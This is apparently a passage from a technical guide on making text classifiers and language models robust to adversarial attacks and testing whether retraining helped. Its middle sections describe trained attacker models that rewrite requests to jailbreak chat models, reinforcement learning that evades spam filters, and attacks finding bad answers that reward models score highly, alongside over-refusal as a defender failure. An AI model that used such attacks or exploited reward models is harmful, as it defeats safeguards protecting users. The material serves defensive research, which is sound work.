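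Zhao and colleagues tested three entailment classifiers on 1,260 sentences. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.12 for the classifier with 62% accuracy, 0.14 for the one with 70% and 0.26 for the one with 89%. With 100 sentences per round and a step of 0.01, reaching a distance of 0.26 would take about 2,600 queries. A faster version of the search, which starts wide and narrows down, cut the time to about a quarter.

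Fooling more accurate classifiers took larger changes, which is a good sign for the classifiers but made the examples less similar to the original sentences. In a small survey, readers called 81% of the examples against the classifier with 70% accuracy similar to the original, but only 58% of those against the most accurate one. To fool that classifier, the search turned "The man is walking his dog" into "A man is winning a race". The method copies the label from the original, assuming that nearby vectors have the same meaning. That assumption looks weak when the changes are this large, so I wouldn't train a model on the examples without relabelling them.

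A tester also needs a generator for the right kind of text. OpenAttack, a toolkit of text attacks, provides ready-made generators for only two datasets, SST (film reviews) and SNLI.

*AdvExpander* (2020) uses a generator trained on a much broader collection of sentences and gives it the smaller task of writing short phrases to insert into an existing text, such as "in the neighborhood" after "most people". A small separate network learns by reinforcement which input vectors make the generator produce phrases that mislead the model under attack. The generator's own weights stay frozen to keep its output grammatical.

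On its own, the method was usually weaker than TextFooler. It cut BERT's accuracy on pairs of Quora questions from 91.3% to 44.2%, while TextFooler cut it to 38.1%. But using both methods cut it to 23.8%, compared with 32.8% for TextFooler and BERT-Attack together. The inserted phrases evidently expose errors that word replacement misses. They also worked against a CNN trained with the method of Jia and colleagues to resist word replacement, cutting its accuracy on IMDB from 79.3% to 6.6%. This doesn't contradict the CNN's certificates, which don't cover insertions.

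### Sharing embeddings between generator and classifier

*Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness* (Zhao and Mao, 2023) returned to replacing words in real texts. Its system, GenerAT, starts from DeBERTa-v3, which consists of two networks trained together. One fills in hidden words, and the other detects which words in a text are replacements. Zhao and Mao call the second network the discriminator, but they also fine-tune it as the classifier.

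For each batch of training texts, GenerAT computes the direction in which a change to the embeddings would most worsen the classifier's predictions. It then hides some randomly chosen words, adds a small shift in that direction to the embeddings, and uses the generator to fill in the hidden words. The classifier and generator share an embedding table, so a direction computed for the classifier should also be meaningful in the generator's embeddings. The output consists of real words, which avoids the mismatch between shifted embeddings and actual text in methods such as FreeLB.

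The classifier then trains on

$$L_{\text{task}} + 1.5\, L_{\text{detect}} + 4\, L_{\text{same}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original text. The second trains the classifier to identify which words the generator replaced, so each text provides feedback on every word as well as on the label. The third penalises differences between the predictions for the original and altered versions.

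GenerAT averaged 80.1% on AdvGLUE, the human-checked collection of altered texts, compared with 70.1% for ChatGPT and 45.7% for the best robust training method on the larger version of BERT. But much of this lead is due to the model GenerAT started from.

| Training of DeBERTa-v3 (large) | Average on AdvGLUE |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.9% |
| With generated texts, no detection | 71.1% |
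| With detection, no generated texts from the gradient attack | 73.7% |
| Both | 80.1% |

GenerAT therefore added 13.2 points, still a large gain. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because the published part of AdvGLUE has only about a hundred examples per task. Zhao and Mao also appear to have chosen the weights 1.5 and 4 using one of the five AdvGLUE tasks, which would make the result for that task somewhat too favourable. They didn't test whether the generator chooses more harmful words with the gradient than without it.

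GenerAT does not filter out examples whose meaning has changed. In one printed example, a question about an astronaut dying on the International Space Station becomes a question about one dying on Mars. If the task is to decide whether this question matches another about the Space Station, the right answer may change, but the third loss term still trains the classifier to keep its prediction. Accuracy on ordinary GLUE tasks was still high, averaging 92.4%. Training took between 17 minutes and almost 44 hours on one graphics processor, depending on dataset size.

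### Signs that training has gone wrong

Wong is unusually frank about the failure of an experiment that used reinforcement learning to rewrite 1,717 spam emails so that a simple word-counting filter would accept them. The reward combined the filter's error with a similarity score from a separate network. The experiment did not use a discriminator to judge whether text was real or fake.

Early in training, the generator made some sensible changes, such as removing "prize". These raised the filter's confidence that one email was legitimate from about 4 in 100 trillion to 4 in 10 billion, a 10,000-fold increase but still far too low for the email to be accepted. The generator then began producing text unrelated to the original emails. It strung together words from the business emails of Enron, the company whose messages made up the legitimate class. One result included "consulting hourahead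 calculation terminated agenda". The filter accepted such texts with high confidence, and the reward for this outweighed the penalty for the lost meaning. Within one to four passes through the data, the generator was repeating a few words in every version of the experiment.

A developer can catch label drift by reading samples throughout training. A rising success rate is a warning if the share of valid texts falls at the same time, as happened when Ren and colleagues removed their discriminators. Repetition is easier to measure automatically, by counting the word sequences that texts share, but the result depends on the threshold. Ren and colleagues report that over 70% of a million generated texts were "unique". They counted a text as unique if no other text shared 80% or more of its four-word sequences, so up to 30% may have been near-copies.

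When a generator stops finding errors, the classifier may have become robust, or the generator may be stuck. A search-based attack such as TextFooler can help distinguish the two. If it still finds valid failures in the same classifier, the generator has missed them.

Training can also be unstable from one run to the next. Zhao and colleagues had to balance the sizes of the generator, discriminator and inverter carefully to avoid a collapse. The developer should save the generator at regular intervals, since the best version may come well before the last.

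### Language models as attacker and defender

Large language models already write fluent text, so a developer can skip teaching the generator to write. Several groups now use reinforcement learning to train one model to attack and another to defend. These attackers rewrite whole requests, usually to make the defender give a harmful answer or refuse a harmless request.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model acts as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers it. A separate judge model checks whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns a reward for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless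 ones, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the request's original intent, much as the per-label discriminators preserve a review's sentiment.

Training the attacker and defender together, known as self-play, worked better than training either alone. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the rate of harmful answers on the WildJailbreak benchmark fell from 74.2% to 50.5% when the defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, and to 37.2% with self-play. On another benchmark, DAN, the rate was about 10% with either method. An attack that adapts over several turns succeeded 76% of the time before self-play and 66% after.

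When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker and kept the defender fixed, both of the older failures appeared. The attacker used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play, and it often changed the intent of the original request.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender would answer every prompt safely if training reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to even one prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies couldn't have been in equilibrium.

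The proof doesn't show that training reaches such a state, and "safe" only means safe according to the judge model. Training also adds rewards that the basic game lacks. Liu and colleagues treat these as constraints on the players and say the same proof still applies. I doubt this, because one of the constraints forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, and the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything.

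*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGRPO, which trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender, and switches between them every few steps. The researchers compare this to a GAN because one score enters the two models' rewards with opposite signs. The defender also gets a reward for helpful answers to harmless requests, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

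The attacker makes several attempts at each request, and each attempt's reward $r$ counts relative to the others:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt fails completely, the rewards are all equal and the attacker learns nothing from that group. This is one reason why a weak attacker can get stuck. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started both models from scratch, the defender dominated, so they train the attacker alone first.

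The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a defender with 7 billion parameters. The first four columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, and the last gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it answered. AdvGame is a 2025 system that also trains two models.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
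| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |

AdvGame produced the safest defender overall but made it refuse more harmless requests. AdvGRPO produced a safer defender when it used the larger attacker. The Self-RedTeam figures come from the AdvGame paper. Liu and colleagues, who created Self-RedTeam, report better results for the same base model on DAN (22.2%) and on harmless requests answered (96.0%) but a worse result on WildJailbreak (48.9%), so the ranking in the table is uncertain.

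AdvGRPO's attacker also became repetitive. Two techniques meant to vary its wording didn't lead it to try new strategies, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this narrowness explains the weak result on DAN. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly. Results varied between runs. Without the attacker's head start, the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak averaged 32.1% instead of 21.8%, but with only three runs and a standard deviation of 17 points, the difference could be due to chance.

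### Attacking reward models

A reward model scores the answers of a language model, and developers use the scores to train that language model. If the reward model gives high scores to bad answers, the language model will learn to produce them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to find such answers before this happens. Their method, Adv-RM, needs some way of telling that an answer is bad without asking a person, and it uses a second reward model for this. If $R_1$ is the score from the tested model and $R_2$ the score from the second, the attacker's reward for an answer is

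$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 \quad \text{if } R_1 \text{ is above the average for ordinary answers},$$

and a much lower value otherwise. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the tested model likes and the second model dislikes. If both models wrongly like a bad answer, the method misses it.

An attack counted as a success only if the new answer was worse than the ordinary one but scored higher. Human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 79% to 100% of samples against three leading reward models of the time. One of these models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation. TextFooler succeeded in only 13% to 20% of samples, but the comparison is hardly fair because TextFooler is designed to keep the meaning the same.

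For retraining, Bukharin and colleagues paired each bad answer with an ordinary one, marked the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 pairs to the training data. They repeated the attack and the training once, and the attack then stopped working. A language model could also train against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before its answers got worse. This was separate evidence that the reward model had improved, since the failed attack alone could have meant that the attacker was stuck. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs reduced the benefit, probably because the attacker's answers were too alike. The full procedure took 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

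### When a generator is worth its cost

Ren and colleagues' generator took about an hour to train on MR and three hours on IMDB. It then took 0.014 seconds per text, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger, so it saves time overall only after about 100,000 texts on MR and 300,000 on IMDB. By comparison, A2T's training needs only 4,000 examples per round on IMDB.

The generator makes up for its training time after fewer examples if it replaces a slower attack. A2T took about six seconds per IMDB review against BERT, so it could process about 1,800 reviews in three hours of generator training. However, training a generator against BERT would take longer than training it against a small convolutional network. The developer would also have to train the generator further each time they retrained the classifier, because the classifier's errors will have changed.

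A search-based attack is the better choice for auditing a BERT-sized classifier. Unlike a generator that writes from scratch, it gives a success rate for real texts and shows which word changes caused each error. For retraining, A2T or SemRoDe is also easier to run, and nobody seems to have shown that a generator protects better against other attacks for the same computing time.

A generator makes more sense when the developer has few labelled texts to alter, or expects attackers to rewrite whole messages. Both could be true for a platform fighting spam. The bank probably doesn't need a generator, since it can use an existing language model to phrase financial advice in many ways and have staff check the labels.

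Training a text generator against the model is most justified for chat models, because their attackers keep changing tactics and a language model can serve as the attacker from the start. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, self-play added 44% to 48% to the training time, which is modest given the improvement on WildJailbreak. The developer should still mix in attacks from other sources, because a trained attacker tends to settle on a few tactics.

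## Testing whether retraining made the model more robust

A good score on the texts that fooled the old model proves very little about whether retraining made the new one more robust. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed why by retraining BERT with no attempt to make it more robust. They attacked a fine-tuned BERT with TextFooler and saved the altered texts. Then they fine-tuned BERT again on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The table shows accuracy on the saved texts and under a new attack, in percent.

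| Model | Saved texts, SST-2 | New attack, SST-2 | Saved texts, IMDB | New attack, IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT that TextFooler attacked | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| New seed, first run | 45.4 | 3.5 | 76.6 | 1.6 |
| New seed, second run | 45.8 | 3.0 | 76.2 | 2.5 |

A model trained with a new seed gets many of the saved adversarial texts right, but it has different weak points, which a new attack finds just as easily. A new seed alone might therefore account for most of the 94.0% that an A2T-trained BERT scored on old IMDB examples.

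The saved texts are still useful as a quick first check, because a model that fails on most of them has learned little from retraining. A report of this score should also give the score of an ordinary model trained with a new seed, and should state whether each figure came from saved texts or from a fresh attack on each model. Si and colleagues had to email some researchers to find out which test they had used.

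### A new attack on the new weights

The next step is to attack the old and new models separately, on the same unused texts and with the same rules and query limit. If $b$ texts survive the attack only with the new model and $c$ only with the old one, the change in after-attack accuracy over $n$ texts, with its 95% margin, is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

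Suppose after-attack accuracy on 500 texts rises from 40% to 48%, with $b = 90$ texts that only the retrained model gets right under attack and $c = 50$ that only the original model does. The gain is 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 4.6 points. Treating the results as two separate samples would give a margin of 6.1 points. Neither margin accounts for random variation between training runs.

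People should also read a new sample of the successful attacks, because the validity correction from the old sample may make the new model look worse than it is.

Si and colleagues used new attacks to test their training method, which adds adversarial examples and then blends pairs of training texts by averaging their internal vectors and their labels in the same proportions. RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under a new TextFooler attack rose from 6.4% to 51.8% with this method, and to 12.5% with adversarial examples alone. But blended labels also teach a model to give less extreme confidence scores, and TextFooler uses those scores to guide its search. Higher accuracy under a new attack therefore doesn't by itself show whether the model is more robust or its scores are just harder to search with.

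### When extreme confidence hides the failures

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, made a model look robust without changing a single answer. They started with a DeBERTa classifier that labelled 88.96% of MR film reviews correctly. If $l_c$ is the network's raw score for label $c$, they computed its confidence as

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}.$$

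When the temperature $T$ is 1, this is the ordinary softmax. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is highest, so the predicted labels stay the same at any temperature. A low temperature only makes the model more confident. Here it raised average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%.

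Every altered text that fooled the original classifier would also have fooled the rescaled one, but TextFooler no longer found many of them. On AG News, rescaling raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%, which a developer could easily mistake for a real gain in robustness.

The search fails because TextFooler ranks words by how far the confidence falls when it deletes them. Suppose the raw scores for the two labels differ by 4, and deleting one word cuts the difference to 2. At a temperature of 1, the confidence falls from 98.2% to 88.1%, which marks the word as important. At a temperature of 0.1, the differences become 40 and 20, and the confidence falls by only about two parts in a billion. 32-bit arithmetic rounds both confidences to exactly 1, so the deletion appears to have no effect. The same thing happens when TextFooler compares replacement words.

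Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for the two versions of the classifier. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 means the same order. With two labels and exact arithmetic, the temperature would not change the order, so rounding probably causes most of the difference.

A developer can cause this by accident. DDi-AT, an adversarial training method adapted from image classifiers, rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each weight update, a step called gradient normalisation. Raina and colleagues found that this step made models extremely confident even when used in ordinary training. The table shows DeBERTa's results on MR, in percent.

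| Training | Average confidence | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97.08 | 17.82 | 17.80 |
| Ordinary, outputs rescaled | 99.98 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 99.96 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| DDi-AT | 99.97 | 56.54 | 18.36 |
| PGD on embeddings, with gradient normalisation | 99.96 | 58.02 | 17.73 |
| ASCC, with gradient normalisation | 99.97 | 54.32 | 15.13 |

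The last column comes from a simple correction. Using unaltered validation texts $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the tester finds the temperature that makes those labels most probable:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log P(y_i \mid x_i; T).$$

The tester then attacks a copy of the model that uses $T_a$, and runs the resulting texts through the original model. The apparent gains in the table almost disappear.

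Very low confidence can also weaken an attack. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until the average confidence was 50.00007%, accuracy under TextFooler rose only to 20.98%, but under DeepWordBug, which alters characters, it rose from 20.11% to 32.18%. The simple correction didn't work here, so they had to search for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage, which brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.82%. This search is slower because each temperature requires a new attack.

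Testing on saved adversarial examples can't replace recalibration. The DDi-AT model had 52.47% accuracy on texts that had fooled the ordinary DeBERTa, far above its 18.36% under the recalibrated attack. Label-only attacks such as HLA offer another check, because they don't use confidence scores and so aren't affected by the temperature.

Some gains remained after recalibration. Without gradient normalisation, PGD gave 19.90% and FreeLB 19.50%, about two points above ordinary training. Adding DeepWordBug examples to the training data gave 22.36%. ASCC, at 15.10%, was worse than ordinary training.

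Raina and colleagues got a larger improvement by setting the temperature to 200 during training. This pulls the predicted probabilities together, so the raw scores have to move further apart to fit the labels. They suggest that the wider gap makes the label harder to flip. With gradient normalisation, accuracy under a recalibrated TextFooler attack rose from 18.79% to 26.83%, while clean accuracy fell by one point. The best combination, with ASCC, reached 27.36%. These gains are real but much smaller than the false ones in the table.

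A developer who has the raw scores can recalibrate quickly, so every new attack that uses confidence should include recalibration. An average confidence above 99.9% or close to an even split between the labels is a strong warning sign.

### Attacks left out of training

Running TextFooler again on the retrained model tests only the kinds of change that TextFooler makes. The developer also needs attacks that were not used in retraining, including at least one that gets its replacement words from a different source. If real attackers can add sentences or disguise letters, the tests should cover those changes too.

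In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained text-message spam filters on some attacks and held others back for testing. The filters' robustness carried over almost completely to similar held-out attacks, but poorly to homoglyphs. These are characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes, so the filter receives different tokens even though the word looks the same to a reader.

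*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, is a larger comparison that covers reward models and two kinds of search model, retrievers and rerankers. A retriever turns a search query and a passage into separate vectors and compares them. A reranker reads the query and passage together and reorders the retriever's results.

These attacks don't need to preserve meaning. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a bad answer until it outscores a good one. A sentence-insertion attack succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence raises the score of a relevant passage or good answer.

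To train against such edits, Tamber and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss $L$:

$$L + w\,\max\left(0,\; s(\tilde{x}) - s(x)\right)^2.$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of the original text, $s(\tilde{x})$ is the score of the edited text, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies only when an edit raises the score. The combined method uses simple character and word edits, HotFlip swaps, inserted sentences, and PGD shifts to the embeddings. The table gives attack success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters, with the average number of search steps in brackets.

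| Trained on | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attacks | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Character and word edits | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding shifts | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

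Combined training cut the success rate of HotFlip swaps by about 31 percentage points. Swaps proposed by a masked language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time, though they took an average of 83 steps instead of 49. These averages count each failed search as 512 steps. Among successful attacks, the average rose from about 73 to 141 steps for HotFlip swaps and from about 45 to 70 for masked-model swaps.

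The reward model may have been right in some of those masked-model successes, because enough edits can turn a bad answer into a better one. One printed answer originally explained how to build a generator of racial slurs. After 195 swaps, it ended by stating that generating racist content was illegal, and a reward model may be right to prefer that ending. Tamber and colleagues had no human readers check whether the edited answers were still worse than the good ones.

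Training on word swaps didn't reliably protect against inserted sentences. Inserted sentences fooled the reranker 21.1% of the time after ordinary training, 21.8% after training on HotFlip swaps and 23.0% after training on character and word edits. Training on inserted sentences cut the rate to 0.2% but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with HotFlip swaps. For reward models, by contrast, training on inserted sentences also made every kind of swap take longer.

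The position of a change can matter as much as its type. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained spam classifiers to resist strings of tokens added to the end of an email. The larger models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through the text, but no model reliably kept its robustness when the string came at the start.

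The strength of the attack used in training also affects robustness. Models trained against GCG, a strong gradient-based attack, also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that doesn't use the tested model's gradients. Training against an attack that used random tokens gave small models some protection against GCG but gave larger models little. A developer who can train against only one attack should therefore choose a strong one and keep others for the test.

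### Larger attack budgets

Retraining may only make errors take longer to find. Tamber and colleagues attacked two retrievers using character and word edits, first with a small search and then with one that could try up to 16 times as many versions of each text.

| Retriever | Up to 8,192 versions | Up to 131,072 versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained strongly on these edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

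Retraining seems to have removed seven-eighths of the failures when we test with the small search, but it removed about a fifth when we test with the larger one. The first figure is relevant only if something limits the attacker's queries. The larger search gives a better estimate for an attacker who has a copy of the model, because that attacker has no such limit.

If attacks succeed equally often against the old and new models at the largest search budget, retraining has only made adversarial examples take more searching to find. The larger search should also use recalibrated outputs, because a bigger budget won't help much if the confidence scores can't guide the search.

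Howe and colleagues studied how the compute needed by attackers and defenders grows. Their attacks append 10 or 25 tokens to a text without changing its existing words, so the results may not carry over to word swaps. One appended string began "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". A reader would notice it, but it wouldn't turn a work email into spam.

In each round of training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. After more rounds, it was below 5% for models of every size.

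They then measured how much computation an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trained for longer. For each model size, the relationship was roughly

$$\text{attack computation} \propto (\text{training computation})^{s}, \qquad s < 1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, the defender would have to quadruple the training to double the computation the attacker needs. If both sides doubled their computation, the attack would succeed more often. At the model sizes tested, up to about 12 billion parameters, attackers therefore gained more from extra computation than defenders did.

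This compares growth rates, not total effort. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker has to search again for each text unless an example works more than once. An attack can therefore take more effort than it is worth, even when the growth rates favour the attacker.

### Whether a larger model would help

A developer whose retrained model is still easy to fool could switch to a larger one, but in experiments by Howe and colleagues, size helped only on some tasks. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words.

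Reward models also show no consistent link between size and robustness. Tamber and colleagues tested three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, which as far as they knew had no adversarial training. HotFlip swaps succeeded 86.3% of the time against the version with 1 billion parameters, 68.3% against the one with 3 billion and 88.0% against the one with 8 billion. Inserted sentences worked best against the largest version.

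Larger models learn more from each adversarial example. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more computation, and so did the training as a whole. A larger model is therefore a sensible choice when valid examples are scarce, for instance because people have to check every label. When computing time is limited, a smaller model can go through more rounds.

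Attacks also took more compute as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continued, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model could take more compute than defending it. None of the models they tested had reached that point.

### Accuracy on ordinary and unfamiliar texts

The developer should also compare the retrained model's accuracy on unaltered texts (clean accuracy) with the old model's, both overall and for each class, to check that it still does its original job. High clean accuracy doesn't show that a model is robust, so the developer still needs to test it with attacks. In one experiment in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), fine-tuning BERT on a different dataset before the main one raised its clean accuracy from 78.0% to 80.8%. The A2T attack's success rate also rose, from 25.4% to 33.0%, so after-attack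 accuracy fell from 58.2% to 54.2%. Under the TextFooler attack, the same change raised after-attack accuracy from 26.0% to 29.0%. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks would have missed the opposite result from the other.

The developer should also test the model on texts from other sources, as Altinisik and colleagues did with Yelp reviews. For the bank's financial-advice check, these texts could be replies about products missing from the training data, or replies from a newer version of the bank's chatbot.

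An average score over several datasets can rise even when the score on one of them falls sharply. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever with strong embedding shifts and tested it on 12 collections of search queries. The average quality score for the top ten results rose from 57.0 to 57.3. The score on climate claims, which were not in the training data, rose from 31.3 to 35.8, but the score on Natural Questions, which was in the training data, fell from 51.6 to 42.5. That drop would matter a great deal to a company whose users mostly ask factual questions.

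For a reward model, the developer can also check whether the retrained version produces a better chatbot. Tamber and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models. They then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the copies' answers to 1,774 prompts.

With the strongest combined training, the adversarially trained reward model led to the better answer 46.5% of the time and the worse one 42.5% under the weaker of two penalties for drifting from the original chatbot. Under the stronger penalty, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. Both differences were statistically significant. The two reward models had almost the same average accuracy on standard benchmarks (67.1% and 66.9%), so those benchmarks would not have revealed the benefit. The judge was a language model, and human judges might have given a different margin.

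### Acting on the results

The tests often give mixed results. The table lists common patterns and their likely causes, starting with the easiest to detect.

| Result after retraining | Likely cause | What to do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gets the old failing texts right, but a new attack succeeds as often as before | The weights have changed without removing the weakness | Ignore the score on the old texts. Generate new examples during training or try SemRoDe |
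| A new attack rarely succeeds until the tester recalibrates the outputs | Extreme confidence hid the errors | Report the recalibrated figure. Look for gradient normalisation or an unusual temperature |
| The gain appears with one seed and disappears with another | Chance | Train with more seeds and report all of them |
| The training attack fails, but a held-out word attack succeeds | The training covered too few replacements, or the held-out attack's examples are invalid | Have people read a sample. If the examples are valid, add replacements from that source to the training |
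| Word swaps fail, but inserted sentences or homoglyphs succeed | The training didn't include that type of change | Add it to the training. For homoglyphs, also convert the characters to a standard form before classification |
| The attack fails with a small budget and succeeds with a large one | Errors are harder to find but still there | Compare the cost with what a real attacker would spend. Limit queries, or train against a stronger search |
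| Robustness improves, but accuracy on ordinary texts falls | False labels in the new examples, or training that is too strong | Check the labels, then use fewer examples or a smaller penalty. Keep the old model if the extra errors cost more than the attacks |
| Accuracy holds on the usual test set but falls on other sources | The model has adapted too closely to the altered training texts | Add ordinary texts from those sources and retrain |
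| The gain holds in every test, but the corrected success rate is above the release limit | The model has improved, but not enough | Send low-confidence texts to a person, try a larger model, or delay the release |
| The gain holds in every test, and the success rate is below the limit | A real improvement against the changes tested | Release the model. Repeat the tests after any change to its weights |
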